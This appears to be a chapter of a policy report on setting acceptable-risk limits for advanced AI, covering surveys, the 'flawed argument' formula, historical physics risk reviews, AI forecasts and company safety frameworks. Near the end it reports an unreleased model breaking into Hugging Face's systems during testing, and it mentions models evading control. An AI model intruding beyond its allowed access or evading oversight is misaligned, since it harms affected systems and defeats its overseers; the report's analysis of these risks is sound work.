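Approval by elected representatives is the most realistic substitute for each person's consent. The Wingspread statement on precaution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, calls for an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes the people who may be affected. Extinction would affect everyone, and the US Congress represents about 4% of the world's population, so its approval would leave the other 96% without a say unless their governments also agreed. Approval also means little if developers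 keep their risk estimates secret, or if voters can't reverse the decision once people have downloaded the model.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys could help by showing what chance of catastrophe people would accept, but recent ones have mostly asked how likely a catastrophe is.

- **US voters, May–June 2026:** in a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said that human extinction because of AI was likely, as Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.
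- **US adults, October 2025:** YouGov asked 1,770 people about possible futures for Yahoo, according to Android Central. It found that 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep getting better but "never surpass human intelligence".
- **Americans, published July 2026:** the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. The question didn't mention a probability of disaster.
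- **Audience at a Harvard event:** *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, but the audience had chosen to attend. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question.

The regulator can't derive a risk limit from any of these results. Someone can think extinction unlikely and still find the chance intolerable. The voters who didn't rank AI among their top two issues haven't thereby accepted the risk, since they may be more worried about their rent. The YouGov result also casts doubt on any claim that the public has tacitly agreed to the risk, because most respondents didn't expect the technology that the leading developers say they are building.

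A more useful survey would describe an AI system's benefits to one group of people and ask whether the government should allow it if its yearly chance of killing everyone were 1 in 1,000. Other groups would get the same question with a chance of 1 in 1 million or 1 in 1 billion. If all the groups gave similar answers, the regulator would learn that people weren't responding to the number.

### The charge of gambling with lives

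In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company was trying its best. But he also put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (Scribner, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, 2026).

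Ten per cent over a decade is about 1% a year, which is 100 times the maximum risk that British regulators allow an industrial site to impose on a member of the public. Hubinger's estimate covers AI in general, not just his employer's systems. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25% and have continued to build AI.

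Hubinger's assurance addresses the charge of carelessness, but Coxon's word "gambling" also raises the question of whether the people at risk have agreed to it. Even a careful person may not impose a deadly risk on a stranger, as in Russian roulette, without the stranger's consent.

The companies have a better defence. Scribner explains that a company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call in July for governments to coordinate a slowdown. People have less reason to complain about a careful company if it can show that its work makes everyone safer than they would be if it withdrew. But this argument can't justify the race as a whole. The United States has no mandatory national framework for AI companies, so even Americans have not approved these risks through a law that limits them.

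### People who would die waiting

Delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom argues for launching superintelligence because people will die without it, and a regulator that refuses a licence may be blocking their only hope of a cure.

Failing to cure someone is different from exposing them to a new danger, but this difference doesn't fully answer the point, because a regulator that stops a developer from offering a treatment does more than fail to help. Still, people may stop a rescuer who endangers others. Ambulances may drive through red lights because the added risk is small and anyone might need an ambulance one day, which fits Hansson's rule well, but nobody would let an ambulance take a 1% chance of killing the whole city.

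The ex ante view could justify a surprisingly high risk of extinction. Suppose a patient will live one more year without an AI system and 40 years with it, while a healthy child will live 80 more years either way unless the system kills everyone. If q is the chance of extinction, refusing the licence deprives the patient of 40 × (1 − q) − 1 expected years, and granting it deprives the child of 80 × q. The patient has the stronger complaint until q reaches about 32%. Because the view never adds complaints together, the benefit to one patient could justify a 32% chance of killing 8 billion people, which is a good reason not to use the view to decide questions about extinction.

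Nozick argues that when people ban a risky activity for their own safety, they may owe compensation to anyone the ban seriously disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. He doesn't think neighbours must pay a factory owner for giving up a dangerous process. By analogy, a society that delays an AI system wouldn't owe the developer its lost profits, but it would have a strong reason to spend more on ordinary medical research for patients who have to wait for the system's benefits.

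### The worked case

Suppose the licence's $80 trillion a year is spread unevenly, so that a tenth of the world's people get $91,000 each and the rest get $1,000. The average is still $10,000, and the regulator again values every life at $10 million. The table shows the highest yearly probability that passes each test.

| Test | Limit for 1 million deaths | Limit for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits exceed total losses | None | 1 in 1,000 |
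| Every person gains, and anyone could be a victim | 8 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Every person gains, and all the victims would live in one country of 10 million people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| As in the row above, but everyone must gain at least ten times what they risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The last row is one possible reading of a fair share, and the factor of ten is only an illustration. When every person has to gain, the limit on risk depends on the people who benefit least. If some people got no benefit, no risk would be acceptable.

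Payments could solve that part of the problem. At an extinction risk of 1 in 1 million a year, each person's expected loss is worth $10, and paying everyone on Earth slightly more than that would take only about a thousandth of the licence's benefits. But people could be paid without having agreed to the risk, and the payments would not compensate future generations who will never exist if the system fails.

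Even the strictest row is much looser than the limits from British practice, because each test compares gains and losses for one person at a time. The regulator should keep those stricter British limits. As conditions of the licence, the developer would have to show that people in every affected country gain more than they risk, and publish its risk estimates before those countries' governments decide whether to approve the limits.

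## Testing whether an estimate of very low risk can be believed

When a developer publishes an estimate that puts its system's risk under the limits, governments still have to decide whether to believe it. Many of the limits the regulator might adopt lie between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody can check an estimate that low by counting accidents, so it has to come from an argument, which may be wrong.

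The text to read first is *Probing the Improbable* by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010. Section 2 contains the formula and section 4 applies it to particle colliders.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1 billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

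P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Say a developer claims a risk of 1 in 1 billion, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the risk is 1% if the argument is flawed:

(1 in 1 billion × 0.999) + (1% × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000

That is 10,000 times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a claim of 1 in 1 trillion would give practically the same answer. Ord and colleagues use a risk of 1 in 1,000 for the flawed case in their example, and get about 1 in 1 million. The risk in the flawed case is the hardest number to estimate, because it requires judging how dangerous the activity would seem to someone who had never heard the safety argument.

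A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims. With a moderate estimate, errors in the two directions might cancel out, but an estimate of 1 in 1 billion can be too high by at most 1 in 1 billion, while it can be too low by far more. Allowing for flaws hardly matters for large risks, where it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

Ord and colleagues answer the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks balance. This reply wouldn't help a developer whose system has abilities that appear in published disaster scenarios.

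They also apply the formula to their own paper. Their argument might lead them to revise a reported risk of 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 1 million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value, the estimate would still be about 1 in 10 million.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. Ord and colleagues cite one statistical model in which the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dosing error. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding or copying.

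None of these figures directly measures how often safety arguments fail. Most rounding errors don't change a conclusion, and people who check a calculation of catastrophic risk probably take more care than staff on a busy hospital ward. But retraction rates leave out papers whose flaws nobody notices. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems reasonable for a well-checked argument in physics but optimistic for one in a young field.

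An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it, which was a failure of theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The chance that an argument is sound is therefore

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

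For AI, the theory and the model are the weak points. If a regulator gives the theory and the model each a 90% chance of being adequate, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 20% chance of a flaw. If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is about 1 in 500, rather than the claimed 1 in 1 billion. These inputs are made up, but a regulator would need good reasons to use much smaller chances of error.

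### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists at Berkeley to work on designing an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the fire could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe checked the calculation and soon concluded that this would not happen. Oppenheimer still took the danger seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

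The physicists went ahead with the first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

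The figure of "three in a million" comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The 1946 report contains no such probability. Bethe rejected the story in the 1970s and said that ignition had never been possible.

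If Buck was right, a few scientists accepted about 7,000 expected deaths, in a world of 2.3 billion people, without asking anyone else. On Bethe's account, the risk was zero if the argument was sound, but the second term of the formula still applied. Later bombs, some more than a thousand times as powerful, supported Bethe's conclusion, but nobody had that evidence in 1945.

In 1954, the same laboratory, Los Alamos, badly miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes, so expertise and care do not by themselves make a model reliable.

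### The safety reviews of the Brookhaven collider

In 1999, newspapers reported fears that the Brookhaven laboratory's new collider could destroy the Earth. One fear was that it would produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to review the danger, a separate group published its own analysis, and Posner later examined the case.

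Both groups relied partly on cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. But debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would usually fly off at high speed, while a collider could produce slower debris, which would have more time to react. The separate group therefore considered cosmic rays that collide in open space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down, end up in new stars and make them explode. The group concluded from the number of exploding stars astronomers see that the risk was below 2 in 1 billion per year of operation.

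The physicist Adrian Kent criticised both analyses in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004). The separate group's limit comes to 2 in 100 million over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. The most cautious limit from the laboratory's own reviewers allowed up to 60,000. Kent argued that such limits could not be reassuring on their own. He thought the risk should be no more than about 1 in 10^15 a year to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, even without counting future generations. Posner's calculation assumed an annual risk 100 million times as high as that.

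The figures of 120 and 60,000 deaths are upper bounds rather than best estimates, and the laboratory's reviewers also had theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible. Kent's criticism is still fair when applied to anyone who presented the bounds as sufficient. He also found mistakes in how different versions of the reports stated the probabilities.

The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a different flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this by using evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below 1 in 1 trillion a year. The original argument was flawed, but its conclusion that the risk was low still held, which is why the formula needs a separate number for the risk if the argument is flawed.

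Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the strangelet analysis. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Even if the yearly risk is only 1 in 1 million when the argument is flawed, this adds 3 in 1 billion to the overall yearly risk, which is more than the analysis's own upper bound.

### How independent arguments help

Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider would not create black holes that destroyed the Earth. Several theories imply that small black holes would evaporate quickly. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have created charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black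 holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1 million. If the risk is 1% when both fail, that case adds 1 in 100 million to the total risk.

Shared assumptions remove much of this benefit. If a flaw in the first argument means a 10% chance that the second is flawed too, the probability that both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the added risk is 1 in 1 million. Two AI safety arguments that both assume a model behaves the same way after testing as during it could easily fail together.

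*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the collider arguments spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. No set of human arguments could justify that much confidence. Ord and colleagues concluded that the collider's safety report should not settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Many physicists would think that risk is far lower, but Ord and colleagues wanted an argument for that estimate too.

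### How people estimate the risk from AI

Current estimates of AI risk come mostly from surveys and forecasts. The table converts some of them into yearly probabilities, assuming the risk stays constant over the period. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.

| Forecasters | Event | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
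| Superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Concerned experts in a structured debate | AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 1 in 350 |
| Sceptics in the same debate | Same | 0.12% | 1 in 64,000 |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2050 | 2% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | Same | 6% | 1 in 390 |

The 2022 figures come from a tournament described in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the organisers offered money for persuading other participants, but few people changed their minds. In the debate, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why 22 forecasters and experts disagreed. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and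 whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

Estimates of AI risk differ partly because people expect different rates of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

The institute also asks AI models for forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports answers from four models, which for 2050 fall between 1.5% and 7.5%. An AI model recently matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, which is some reason to take these figures seriously. But two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four were presumably trained on many of the same texts, so their answers are not independent.

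In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging such numbers is useful. Forecasters usually improve by setting a deadline and checking the result, which doesn't work for human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, which people can check.

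Those checks will be slow to settle anything. The experts in the 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050. They thought that if it happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031, so they gave about a 15% chance of it happening by then. If a sceptic puts that chance at 5%, the odds that the experts are right rather than the sceptic will triple if the event happens by 2031, but fall by only about a tenth if it doesn't.

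In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tries to reason about the probability from the arguments themselves. He describes layers of argument, in which each objection has a standard reply and each reply has its own objections. He used to argue that AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone, and now classes that as a first-layer argument. He remains too uncertain to defend any position, but he agrees that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worthwhile, because it would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

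His layers help in judging a safety argument. A developer that answers only the first objection to its claim has given the claim little support, and a regulator should assume a higher chance of a flaw until the developer has also addressed the replies to its answer. The same applies to arguments that disaster is likely.

### What risk models can and cannot do

Risk modelling involves breaking a route to disaster into steps and estimating each one, as nuclear engineers have done since the 1970s. Jackson and colleagues compare two recent proposals for AI. One estimates the likelihood and damage of specific scenarios. The other uses a Bayesian network, a map of which events depend on which others, so that analysts can update the estimates after new tests or accidents. Jackson and colleagues also describe a framework that gives bands of risk instead of single probabilities and records the assumptions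 behind those bands.

Dependencies between steps can matter more than the estimate for any single step. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1 time in 100,000. But if a group that completes the first step then has an 80% chance at each of the others, the attack succeeds about 4% of the time, roughly 4,000 times as often. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. They add that public scenarios usually cover one type of danger and leave out some of the steps between the AI system and the harm.

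Jackson and colleagues say that current methods cannot handle the number of variables or their interactions. Experts also struggle to provide reliable probabilities for the networks. Their review concentrates on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI. Such models may soon help with the million-death limit, but they are much further from supporting an estimate of extinction risk.

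### The worked case

The table assumes that each safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and that the arguments are independent. For each limit, it shows the highest risk of disaster, if all the arguments fail, that would still keep the system within the limit. "Any" means the system would meet the limit even if disaster were certain once all the arguments failed.

| Yearly limit | One argument | Two arguments | Three arguments |
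|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Any | Any | Any |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Any | Any |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | Any | Any |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Any |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | Any |
| 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 800 |

For AI, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is too optimistic. If each argument for safety has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% when all of them are flawed, even three independent arguments leave a risk of about 1 in 12,500. A developer of a powerful system might be able to show that the system meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but not a much stricter one.

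Stricter limits are realistic for systems that would do little harm if the argument for their safety were flawed. If a model that only recognises tumours would then have a 1 in 1 million chance of causing extinction, a single argument with a 20% chance of a flaw brings the risk down to 1 in 5 million. Developers of more powerful systems can also reduce the risk that would remain if their argument were flawed, for example by keeping a model on their own servers and testing that they can shut it down. With an extinction limit of 1 in 1 million or below, the regulator would in practice refuse the most powerful systems until safety methods improve, and it should say so openly. No developer could credibly show that such a system meets a limit of 1 in 800 billion.

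Showing that a risk is too high takes much less precision than showing that it is very low. Suppose the regulator is 99% sure that the argument behind Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is wrong, and thinks the risk is zero if so. The 1% chance that the argument is right still gives a risk of 0.1% per decade, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 100 times a limit of 1 in 1 million a year. To dismiss the estimate, the regulator has to be almost certain that it is wrong, but can still demand a plausible mechanism before counting it as credible.

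All the forecasts in the earlier table exceed a limit of 1 in 1 million a year on the total risk from AI. The regulator shouldn't raise its limit for that reason, because a high estimate doesn't make the harm more acceptable. It should presume that a powerful new system is too dangerous and let the developer show why the system's risk is much lower than the forecasts for AI in general. If the developer can't, the regulator should refuse or delay the licence, unless there is good evidence that refusal would leave the world in more danger.

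Disagreement between forecasters matters only if their estimates fall on different sides of the limit. If the limit of 1 in 1 million a year applies to all AI systems together, the sceptics' and the concerned experts' estimates both exceed it. If it applies to each of 20 equally risky systems, the sceptics' estimate per system is about 1 in 1.3 million, just within the limit, and the concerned experts' is about 1 in 7,000. The rule of using the highest credible estimate would then lead to refusal.

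Before applying that rule, the regulator can try to narrow the gap. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise their estimates over several rounds. For an AI licence, the second team would need access to the system and funding that doesn't depend on the developer.

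## Writing the threshold into company policy and law

The hypothetical regulator refuses a licence when the highest credible estimate of a risk exceeds a number. But in late 2026, companies write most of the limits that exist for advanced AI, and the main laws require them to publish and follow their own limits.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) is the text to read first, especially section 6.3 on risk tolerance and section 7.2 on weakened commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is an example of a framework, and section 1 and Appendix A are the parts to read.

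### What the documents require

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own. Twelve had published frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues assessed them.

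The EU's Code of Practice goes further. A developer that signs it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include risk estimates, so a company can include a probability but doesn't have to.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the AI must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. British regulators use a similar death toll, 50, but consider the risk of such an accident intolerable when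 its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 requires the risk to be "material" without giving a numerical probability. Because it requires a single incident, it may also exclude the gradual catastrophes that Vredenburgh describes.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

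The table compares these documents with three company frameworks. It uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026.

| Document | Harm | Trigger | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | "Severe" risks | Thresholds that each company sets | The company | No development or deployment if the risk stays above the threshold |
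| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks, such as loss of control | Risk tiers that each company sets | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office | The company proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| SB 53 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Training with more than 10^26 operations | The company; the state can seek fines | Large developers publish and follow a framework |
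| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | The company; the state can seek fines | Close to SB 53 |
| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | Four capability thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned safeguards and regular risk reports |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "High" and "Critical" capabilities | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk |
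| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm | "Critical capability levels" | Internal governance bodies | An adequate safety case before release |

None of these documents sets a limit on the probability of a harm, though several specify how large the harm must be. Anthropic's comes closest to the regulator's smaller event, because one of its thresholds concerns new biological or chemical weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19, which killed millions.

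SB 53 may also discourage companies from adding a probability to their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promises to keep risk below 1 in 1 million a year gives the state something specific to check, unlike one that promises to act "as appropriate."

### How well companies define the risk they accept

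Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under those criteria, a company should first state the highest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then set pairs of measurable conditions, such as a level of ability and the level of safeguards required once a model reaches it. If the safeguards fall short, the company pauses.

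Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, mostly because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

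The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may be more careful in practice. SaferAI also scored the companies against its own benchmark. But the finding about risk tolerance is easy to check by reading the frameworks, and it still holds for the current ones in the table.

Since early 2026 Anthropic has also published risk reports. It said they would "quantify risk", but their main ratings are words. The August report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 a year and another takes it to mean 1 in 1 million, they will disagree about whether the risk exceeds a limit of 1 in 100,000.

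### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy, in 2023, to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before those models reached the next level of danger. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the company to have the specified safeguards in place before deploying a model that had passed a capability threshold.

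In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second list unilaterally, because total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

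In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

Anthropic's argument is sound for a company surrounded by reckless rivals, but the new policy is weak when nobody knows whether the rivals are reckless. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model to contain catastrophic risk if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that they all have strong safety measures. Without such evidence it may still pause, but it hasn't promised to. It could instead have promised to pause unless it had clear evidence that a less careful rival would take the lead. That would have dealt with the problem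 Anthropic describes and kept most of the original promise.

The policy has some checks. Anthropic must say openly when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small beside that of rivals' models. If a comparison with rivals is a major part of a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

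### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly caused by automation and likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means one year brings as much progress as two normal years. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

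The company came close to this threshold months before it said it had met it. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it said the factor was plausibly above 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which is 2 when rounded to one significant digit, as the FAA rounds launch risks.

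METR then studied Anthropic's progress up to October. Most of METR's team thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. With that much uncertainty, a dispute over whether the factor is 1.97 or 2 has little to do with safety.

On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

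Relying on expectations has a clear advantage, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it is over. But it also makes the decision harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also couldn't share the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from accelerating. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

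At this threshold, Anthropic's plan is to:

- carry out ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats
- test its models' alignment systematically
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, with outside review.

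Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). In October it promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). According to the November filing, the company is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

The policy did not automatically require Anthropic to stop training. It's also unclear whether the strictest duties now apply. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. In its November filing, Anthropic dropped an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but it based the determination on expected progress rather than on current models. A company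 could therefore pass the threshold without having a model that triggers those duties. A regulator should write its rule so that these duties start when the developer determines that it has passed the threshold.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A High capability could increase existing dangers of severe harm, while a Critical one could create new kinds of severe danger. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that earlier OpenAI models had reached only High for cyberattacks.

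On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before. Treating "cannot rule out" as a reason to act is close to the rule of using the highest credible estimate.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The framework also says the company should halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

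OpenAI did pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and tightened limits on its models' network access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It acted partly because of the rating and partly because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework itself, because models were reaching levels that the company had mostly imagined in 2023.

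By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The framework allows a release once the company has sufficiently minimised the risk, so the Critical finding led to a pause in training and stronger controls but didn't prevent the release. Whether releasing Astra was right depends on how often attackers can get past the safeguards, and the framework sets no limit on that rate.

### How a limit can lose its force

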